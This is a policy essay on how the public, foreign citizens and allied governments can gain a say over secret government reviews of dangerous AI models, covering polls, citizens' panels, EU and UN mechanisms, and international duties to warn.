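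A government can publish a rule without revealing how it tests products. The policy consultant De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the United States has done this for decades with export controls. The rules state which encryption key lengths or levels of computer performance make a product subject to the controls, but the government's assessment methods are classified. A company can therefore work out its obligations without learning how the government would attack its product.

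De Mooy proposes five questions that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer about the White House framework. The last column gives examples of what officials could still withhold.

| Question | What De Mooy would make public | What could stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | The kinds of ability that count, the standard of evidence, and how the NSA director decides | The test tasks |
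| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | A maximum period, then release by default unless officials invoke a legal power and explain why | The technical findings behind a longer restriction |
| Who gets early access? | The criteria | Some partners' names |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | A right to written reasons and to appeal to another authority | Passages that would harm national security |
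| What will the public be told, and when? | Yearly figures on the number, length and outcome of reviews, and prompt notice of any restriction, with its basis | Details of particular flaws |

Officials could also publish a simple screen for deciding which models developers should submit. The draft Great American AI Act sets a threshold of 10^26 operations of training computation, and the European Union's threshold is 10^25. A developer can estimate this figure before training starts. But computation is a poor measure of danger, because better methods produce the same abilities with less of it, and a small amount of further training can add new ones. De Mooy would therefore combine the screen with tests for dangerous abilities and checks for later changes to the model. Developers could design models to fall just below a published screen, but they would still not know what the secret tests measure.

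These questions mostly concern fairness to developers. Even with complete answers to all five, a patient would not know how much extra danger officials had accepted on patients' behalf. Releasing a model by default when time runs out is also a value judgment, because outsiders bear the risk if the review is slow. De Mooy favors this default so that officials cannot block a product indefinitely without a legal basis. A citizens' panel might prefer a short automatic extension if testers had already found something alarming.

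De Mooy also wants consequences if officials stop reporting. They would have to notify an inspector general or Congress and keep a public log of any waivers. Repeated failures would send the scheme back to Congress for renewal.

### What American surveys found in 2026

Three polls of American adults in September 2026 asked about the pace and control of AI. They are AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey by CBS News and the polling firm YouGov reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and a Quinnipiac University poll. El Balad's Arabic news report *استطلاع* gives many of Quinnipiac's figures.

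| Poll | Design | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel, September 24–28; margin of error 2.9 points | 64% think AI is developing too quickly, about a quarter think the pace is right, and 8% think it is too slow |
| CBS News and YouGov | 2,051 adults, weighted to match the population, September 16–18; margin of error 2.5 points | Most want to slow AI down, and very few want to stop it completely |
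| Quinnipiac | National poll, published by October 1 | 30% would pause development of powerful AI until its safety can be assessed, 47% would slow it, 14% would keep the present pace, and 5% would speed it up |

The polls consistently show that most Americans would trade some speed for safety. This holds across parties, since 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI is moving too quickly. About eight in ten adults also said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government.

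The wording matters because people readily agree to safety when the question mentions no downside. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, a result that Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) also reports. That is stronger evidence than a question about safety alone, though slower development is still an abstract downside. Someone waiting for a new cancer drug might answer differently if the question mentioned a year's delay to medical research. People also wanted things that can conflict, as 69% thought it important to keep competing with China, while 81% put safety ahead of leading in innovation.

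These findings show that many people want less risk than they think they face now. They don't give officials a threshold, because they don't show how much risk people would tolerate or whether people would put a hospital's safety before a small bank's. They also don't settle whom to trust. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said neither party could do a good job on AI. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites another survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the government or the industry to set limits.

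The polls have had no visible effect on how officials review models. For instance, the White House accord of September 29 was voluntary, and a Quinnipiac poll published within days of it found that 86% of respondents would make standards compulsory.

### Mini-publics on AI

Poll respondents usually answer at once, whether or not they have thought about the subject. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the Deliberative Poll, in which organisers first survey a random sample. The participants then read briefing materials, talk in small groups and question experts before answering the same questions again. A control group answers without deliberating, so the organisers can see which changes came from deliberation.

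AI companies have tried several ways of consulting the public. In 2023, for a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and judge principles for a chatbot to follow. Staff removed duplicates, reworded the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. The political theorist Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this model's answers were less biased in some areas than those of a model trained on Anthropic's own principles. But Landemore complains that in January 2026 a small team at Anthropic wrote a new constitution for Claude with help from a few outside experts and Claude itself, but not the public.

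Meta worked with Stanford University on what it called Community Forums. The first, in 2022, was about bullying in virtual reality and involved more than 6,300 people from 32 countries, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. Two later forums, each with more than 1,000 people, were about how AI chatbots should behave. The forums showed that a company can organise deliberation on a large scale, but they did not cover whether a company should release a model that could attack a hospital.

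More recent mini-publics have not asked that either:

- In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed that state's law on AI in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The law covers software that makes decisions about people, not generative models.
- In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland deliberated for four days at an assembly that the EPFL AI Center organised with the University of Geneva. In an accompanying survey of 734 people, 57% trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, and 42% trusted the Swiss authorities.
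- Participants in a Stanford forum on AI agents favoured using them for low-risk tasks and were cautious about riskier ones, Stanford CDDRL reports.
- About 150 people from all 27 EU countries gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy after three sessions. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* lists AI among the subjects they discussed. The Commission said the proposals would inform its work.

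An American assembly led by the political scientist Baobao Zhang came closer, because its members were to recommend how the US government should deal with AI risk. Expert witnesses would write short memos and answer questions, and the organisers would survey members before and after to see what they had learned. But the assembly was to produce a public report, as Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* explains, and nobody had to act on it.

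In September 2026, a British parliamentary committee recommended a law against certain uses of AI and against developing very powerful systems, such as superintelligence. The committee cannot pass such a law itself. Under its proposal, the government would work out the details after a public consultation, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026).

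### How much power the public gets

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale, called Democracy Levels, for how much of a decision an organisation has handed to the public. The scale was inspired by the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. The table applies it to a hypothetical rule on releasing models that can attack hospitals.

| Level | Who would make the rule |
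|---|---|
| 0 | The company makes it alone |
| 1 | The company asks a citizens' panel for advice and uses what it likes |
| 2 | The panel writes the rule, and the company must adopt it unless it amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | The panel writes the rule, and the company must follow it if it is feasible |
| 4 | As at level 3, but a set event, such as a plan to release a more capable model, starts the process automatically |
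| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how panels meet |

Ovadya and colleagues put both Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's Community Forums on AI at level 1. They put Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions on individual posts, at level 4, although Meta did not design it to represent the public. A process can therefore have power without being representative, so they also ask whether participants are representative and well informed, whether outsiders can manipulate the process, and whether the company can really bind itself. They warn that moving up a level with a bad process could commit a company to a bad decision.

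They think the case for giving the public power is stronger when a decision affects outsiders who can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort. One of their examples is the safety threshold a model must meet before release. A patient whose hospital might be attacked is one such outsider. In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) go further. They would give affected groups a veto over high-risk uses of AI, though they concede that their scheme may overlook strategic manipulation.

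A company could reach level 3 for such a rule without showing the panel any test results. At level 4, if a dangerous finding automatically triggered a panel, convening it would reveal that there was a finding. Panels that met on fixed dates would avoid this, but might meet too late for a particular model.

A government could use its buying power to get companies to follow the public's choice. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years. After three months of training, they would choose three constitutions, the documents that guide how models behave, from a pool that anyone could add to by collecting 100,000 signatures. A company would have to train its models on one of the three to qualify for federal contracts. Companies could decline, but few would want to lose the business. These constitutions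 would not limit how dangerous a model a company may build, but the same kind of council could choose among published limits on risk.

### Deliberation behind closed doors

For questions that do require the secrets, *Who's Tackling Classified AI?* (Deeks, 2023), a Lawfare article, suggests a structured discussion among people who already have access to them. The discussion would use tools like Pol.is, which Taiwan used to find agreement on how to regulate Uber. Participants post short statements and vote on other people's, but they can't reply, which discourages trolling. The software maps which groups agree on what, and participants write new statements to try to win support across groups.

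In Deeks's version, the participants would be officials from the Defense, Justice, State and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. After basic training in AI, they would consider realistic cases, such as whether the CIA should use faked videos to influence a foreign election. Moderators would look for consensus and report to senior policymakers. Deeks anticipates the objection that this leaves the government to police itself, and replies that a diplomat, a CIA officer and a Justice Department lawyer see things differently.

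The exercise might also reveal doubts that junior officials would not raise at a meeting. Deeks designed it for the government's own uses of AI, but officials could use it to review a model as well. However, even a wider range of officials would all work for the executive, and none would have the job of speaking for a hospital's patients. The process would be more useful to outsiders if the government published how much participants had disagreed on each type of case.

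Governments could also give ordinary citizens security clearances. Background checks can take months and cover foreign contacts, debts and drug use, so the people who passed would probably be less representative than those chosen by lot. American jurors, however, can see classified evidence in a criminal trial without a background check, because Congress and the courts did not want the government to vet juries, though a judge can limit what they see. A small panel of citizens could work similarly, with secure rooms and criminal penalties for leaks, but its members could not explain their decision to anyone outside.

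Giving a panel only the gist, as courts do for some excluded people, avoids most of these problems. A panel given the gist of the hospital-hacking model sketched earlier, for example, could argue about how long to delay the release. But the officials who write the gist can steer the panel's answer, so someone independent who can see the full file, such as the public advocate discussed earlier, should check it.

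### Selection, framing and promises to listen

Who takes part can distort the results of any of these exercises. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who chose to attend a talk at Harvard. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similar disaster was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in a 2023 survey. The paper attributes the gap partly to who came, but also to different question wording, the use of ranges instead of exact numbers, and more than two years of progress in AI. A company that surveys its own customers has a similar problem. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in a week, which left out patients who had never used Claude.

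Choosing people by lot helps, although many of those chosen decline, and small groups can be unrepresentative by chance. If the public were evenly divided, a random panel of 40 would split 24 to 16 or more unevenly about a quarter of the time, so a close vote on such a panel is poor evidence of what the public wants. The panel members' reasons may still be useful, and organisers can check them by running a separate second panel.

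The people who write the briefing can also influence the result. A 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death sounds small, but it equals about 1 in 125 over an 80-year life, or nearly 7,000 deaths a year if everyone in Britain faced it. A panel should see all three descriptions, since each is accurate. In Frazier's plan, experts from government and industry would compile the training materials. Critics of government and industry should be able to add material too.

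AI makes public consultations easier to manipulate, since a lobbyist can use it to submit thousands of comments that seem to come from different people. AI tools for consulting the public can also be biased. Landemore would like AI models to help consult hundreds of millions of people, but cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with surveys of people in 88 countries. The models often had more extreme values than the average person, and some were more secular or individualist than any of those societies. If such a model summarised the public's views on AI risk, the summary might reflect its maker's views instead, without anyone noticing. Organisers should publish the original comments so that other people can write their own summaries and compare them with the model's.

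Even a well-run panel may change nothing. In 2019 France gathered 150 citizens chosen by lot to propose climate policies. President Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but he rejected some, and parliament weakened others. In Ireland, by contrast, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended in 2017 that the country liberalise its abortion law. The government held a referendum the next year, and two-thirds of voters agreed. A referendum on each AI model would be far too slow, but a company or government could promise, before a panel meets, to adopt its proposed risk limit or publish its reasons for refusing within, say, 60 days.

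## People in other countries

Elections, lawsuits and citizens' panels mostly work within one country, but an American AI model can put people in other countries at risk. An attacker can use the model against a clinic in Nairobi as easily as against a hospital in Ohio. The clinic's patients can't vote in US elections, so senators don't need their support. American inspectors general and congressional committees check whether US agencies follow the law and how they treat the American public, so they may not count harm to Kenyans as a failure. The all-affected principle would give these patients a claim to be heard, but no one in the US government is responsible for hearing it.

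Foreigners have some rights in the United States. They can request federal records, although intelligence agencies must refuse requests from foreign governments. Foreign governments can also bargain for more rights. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, partly because Europeans had no effective remedy against American surveillance. American companies needed the data, so in 2022 President Biden created a Data Protection Review Court. A European can complain through a data protection authority at home, and an advocate with a security clearance then argues for the complainant's interests. The court tells the complainant only that it either found no violation or ordered a remedy, without saying which. Kenyans cannot use this court, and no similar body hears foreigners' complaints about reviews of AI models.

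### What allied governments learned about encryption

The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on the encryption weaknesses mentions no government other than the US government. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) would not tell journalists whether an attack needed a quantum computer. He said questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, were "for NSA".

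British patients therefore knew less than their government, which left it to another government to explain the secrecy. CNA's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat but risk not immediate* reports that the Prime Minister's spokesperson told the public that banks, phone makers and other organisations would make the necessary changes and that people should keep their devices up to date. This is good advice for someone with a new phone, but it does less for a patient whose hospital runs old equipment. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, but a patient cannot tell whether the hospital's link to its laboratory is in the other 30%.

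The European Union seems to have received less information. On December 3 a European Commission spokesman said that Europe shared the American concerns and assessment, according to Bangla Mirror News' *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (2026). The next day Zerkalo.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности* (2026) summarised a Politico story in which EU countries worried that Washington was not giving them full information. Officials had to weigh the risks and calm the public without much reliable evidence. If both reports are right, the Commission endorsed an assessment it could not check. The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel wondered whether anyone would ever publish the affected algorithms, and expected the most important information to reach Europe late.

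The shortage of information also affects policy. Clubic's *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* explains that EU countries agreed in 2025 to start replacing vulnerable encryption by the end of 2026 and to finish with critical infrastructure by the end of 2030. Germany's cybersecurity agency said further advances might force organisations to move much faster. On November 25, the Commission proposed a law that would let it set binding deadlines if progress in codebreaking justified them. It could hardly judge that progress while only Americans had the most relevant results.

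Even a well-briefed ally usually cannot pass on what it knows, because intelligence agencies share secrets on the understanding that the recipient will not disclose them without the sender's permission. British judges tested this rule in 2010 when they ordered the publication of seven paragraphs summarising American intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay. The Foreign Secretary had objected that publication would endanger intelligence sharing, but an American judge had already made similar facts public, which helped Mohamed's case. Parliament responded in 2013 by stopping courts from ordering the disclosure of sensitive intelligence in such claims.

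A records request would not help a British patient either. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the country's freedom of information law exempts GCHQ's information entirely. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can ask GCHQ what it knew but has no authority over the NSA.

### Testing at Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has a less secretive source of information in its AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science department. No British law requires developers to show AISI their models. Its access began at the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, when OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection AI promised to "deepen access" to their models, according to the Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*.

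The arrangement has worked fairly well. AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026 and published results from simulated attacks. *European regulators sidelined on Anthropic superhacking model* (Haeck and Clark, 2026) reported that Anthropic's restricted release that month excluded many regulators elsewhere in Europe. When AISI publishes its results, a hospital manager in Lagos can read them as easily as one in Leeds. But AISI depends on the companies' goodwill, and a tester who fears losing access may hesitate to embarrass them.

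Foreign governments' access to models may also depend on the US government's permission. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) lists as unknown whether the unpublished White House framework prohibits sharing models with foreign governments. The June order does not forbid this, but the framework could bar sharing a model with anyone else until the American review ends. The order's nondisclosure terms might also stop federal agencies from telling an ally what they found.

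Export controls are a firmer obstacle. As written, the June letter that cut foreign users off from Fable 5 also barred a British official from testing the model's safeguards. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says the restrictions led allies to discuss a future in which they cannot count on access to the best models. It adds that Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does and are outside American controls. A foreign hospital might buy one to find flaws in its software, and would then depend on what a Chinese company and government chose to reveal.

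Britain is trying to secure its position through closer ties with the United States. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a partnership between the two countries to defend critical infrastructure using AI, according to Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*. The partnership could get British hospitals a warning sooner, but it could also give ministers another reason not to criticise American secrecy.

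### The European Union's legal route

EU law entitles officials to information that Britain has to negotiate for. Under the AI Act, developers that sell the most capable models in the EU must report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, even if they are based in California. The office shares some of its work with a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts.

| Who | What they can see | What they can do |
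|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Full safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports | Demand documents, test a model, and recommend that the Commission restrict it or fine its developer |
| Scientific panel | Published evidence, and a developer's information if the Commission agrees to request it | Send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model |
| The public | A list of the models that pose "systemic risk", a summary of each model's training data, and summaries of safety documents where these help to reduce risk | Ask for documents, complain, and vote in European elections |

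The panel's alert is the closest this system comes to an independent warning. Its members do not work for a developer or for the Commission, and an alert allows the Commission to use its investigative powers. But the experts must keep confidential information secret, so they cannot warn a hospital directly. They also must already suspect a danger before they can request the evidence that would confirm it.

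A resident of the EU can ask the Commission for documents, but the Commission can refuse to protect public security or a company's commercial interests. Companies that build products on a model have a specific right to complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. A patient can complain to a national authority, but that authority does not supervise these models. Voters have indirect control over the Commission because they elect the European Parliament, which can dismiss it.

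Companies have to report on a model only once it goes on sale, so the AI Office may learn least about the models they consider too dangerous to sell. The law also doesn't require the NSA to tell the office anything. The Commission proposed a cybersecurity plan for AI in July, but Europe still depended on American models, as the title of Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) indicates.

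When a model is sold in Europe, a patient in Lyon has one advantage over a patient in Ohio, because no U.S. federal law requires the developer to report to American officials. A patient in Nairobi can read the European summaries online but has no vote and no right to file a complaint.

### The UN, the summits and the Manchester Compact

Several international bodies discuss AI on behalf of more countries. None of them has a right to examine an unreleased model.

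| Body | Membership | Access to unreleased models | Powers | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, serving as individuals | None | To publish a yearly report that recommends no particular policy | Members appointed in February 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states, with companies and other groups taking part | None | To discuss | Meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 |
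| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | None, though companies promised access to some governments | To issue declarations and collect voluntary promises | Testing institutes, company safety frameworks and an international scientific report |
| Manchester Compact | The G20: 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | None yet | None yet | A British proposal |

The UN General Assembly created both UN bodies in August 2025 and limited them to non-military uses of AI, which makes it awkward for them to discuss a discovery that a military intelligence agency is handling. The panel reviews existing research, so it can explain to a government without its own experts what scientists know about AI and hacking, but not what a company found last week. No country may have more than two members on the panel, which keeps the countries that build frontier models from dominating it. Only the United States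 and Paraguay voted against appointing the 40 members, while 117 countries voted in favour. Those 117 countries cannot make an American company give them access to its tests.

The summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed in a declaration to work together on the risks. China did not attend the second day, which the hosts reserved for a smaller group of countries with "shared values". Star Tribune reports that the companies and like-minded governments agreed that day on testing before release. Fewer governments therefore got useful access to the models than joined the declaration.

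Context's *Britain's AI Summit* describes fringe events where rights groups and labour organisations complained that the summit neglected harms AI was already causing. Clara Maguire, who runs the journalism nonprofit The Citizens, opposed giving technology companies a forum to report progress on their own voluntary promises. Later summits in Paris and New Delhi drew more countries, but their declarations contained less about dangerous capabilities. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration.

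Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree a Manchester Compact on AI when Britain hosts them in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. The openness guardrail matters most here because developers would report incidents quickly, and governments and the public would be told about the risks. Depending on how negotiators write it, a clinic could receive warnings it can use, or there could be only an annual report that its staff don't read.

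Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that none described AI as a race or a rivalry. This shows that very different governments can agree on language. It is weak evidence that they will share secrets, because the AI principles they adopted in 2019 are not binding and the same governments were competing over chips at the time.

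The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block the compact or remove its substance. In September President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). The summit is also not until November 27 and 28, 2027 (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*), and Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

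Two smaller British promises may help sooner. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. A health ministry that cannot test a model could at least ask AISI what a published result means for its hospitals. AISI would still need the developer's consent to share anything confidential.

### Who speaks for countries with no frontier developer

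Most countries have no frontier developer, no secret channel to the NSA and no market large enough for an AI company to worry about losing. Formally, their governments represent them at the UN, and the African Union represents African countries in the G20. South Africa is the only African country with its own G20 seat, and Trump said in November 2025 that he would not invite it to the G20 summit in Miami.

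Kenya has one unusual advantage because in 2024 it became a founding member of an international network of AI testing institutes. The members have tested published models together, including in Swahili, which can reveal failures that testers working in English would miss. This work is useful, but it doesn't let Kenya examine unreleased models.

Microsoft may do more to protect patients in Nairobi than any diplomat does, because its fixes to Windows also reach Kenya, although nobody chose the company to represent Kenyans.

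Countries without an advanced industry have sometimes won better terms when they had something that others needed. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Four years later the organisation's members agreed on rules under which companies that receive samples help to supply vaccines or other support. Kenya has little it could withhold that an AI company would miss, so it would probably have to bargain as part of a group. The African Union could, for example, ask that one technical team of its choosing receive security warnings at the same time as America's allies.

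### Citizens first, or a duty to warn

A government can give good reasons for protecting its own people first. Americans, for example, pay for the NSA, obey the laws that support it and can vote out the President who directs it. If every government looks after its own citizens, people who know local conditions will protect each population. Warning many foreign governments is also risky because the warning will soon reach a hostile one. Pozen's view that a state owes foreigners less disclosure fits this position.

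Robert Goodin's 1988 article "What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?" treats special duties to citizens as a way of dividing up duties that people owe to everyone. On that account, other states are also responsible for a person whose own state cannot protect them. Kenya cannot examine the American findings, so this division of duties fails to protect the Nairobi patient.

Goodin also noticed that states must often treat foreigners more carefully than citizens. A government may take a citizen's land to build a road if it pays compensation, but it may not take land across the border. Citizens have a stronger claim to their state's help, but foreigners have just as strong a claim not to be harmed. It therefore matters a great deal whether a decision harms people abroad or only fails to help them. A company adds to the danger if it releases a model that makes attacks on clinics easier.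 If it instead finds an old flaw in mathematics, it did not create the flaw, but keeping the flaw for spying, or storing the attack where thieves might get it, would expose people abroad to new risks.

International law sometimes requires a warning even from a state that did not create the danger. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible, without finding that it had laid the mines, because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody. The comparison with encryption is imperfect because the United States does not control mathematics the way Albania controlled its waters. Albania could also have met its duty simply by telling ships to keep out, whereas a detailed warning about encryption may help attackers too.

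After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout before the Soviet Union told its neighbours. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify countries that a nuclear accident may affect. No such treaty covers dangerous AI models. In 2001, the UN's International Law Commission drafted more general articles on hazardous activities that may cause harm across a border. Under the draft, a state must notify and consult the countries at risk, and inform the public there. It may withhold information vital to its security or to protecting industrial secrets, but must still provide as much as it can. The articles are not a treaty. They cover only harm with physical causes, so the theft of a medical record would probably fall outside them.

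Their treatment of secrets would still suit AI well. The United States could keep an attack method secret and repair its own military networks first, but as soon as it was reasonably safe, it would have to tell a foreign health ministry which systems to replace. Consulting every country about each finding would take too long, but governments could agree beforehand on who receives a warning and how far ahead of everyone else an ally may be told. In December a hospital in Nairobi could read the same public advice as one in Ohio, but American agencies promised further information to American hospitals, and no one promised it to the hospital in Nairobi.
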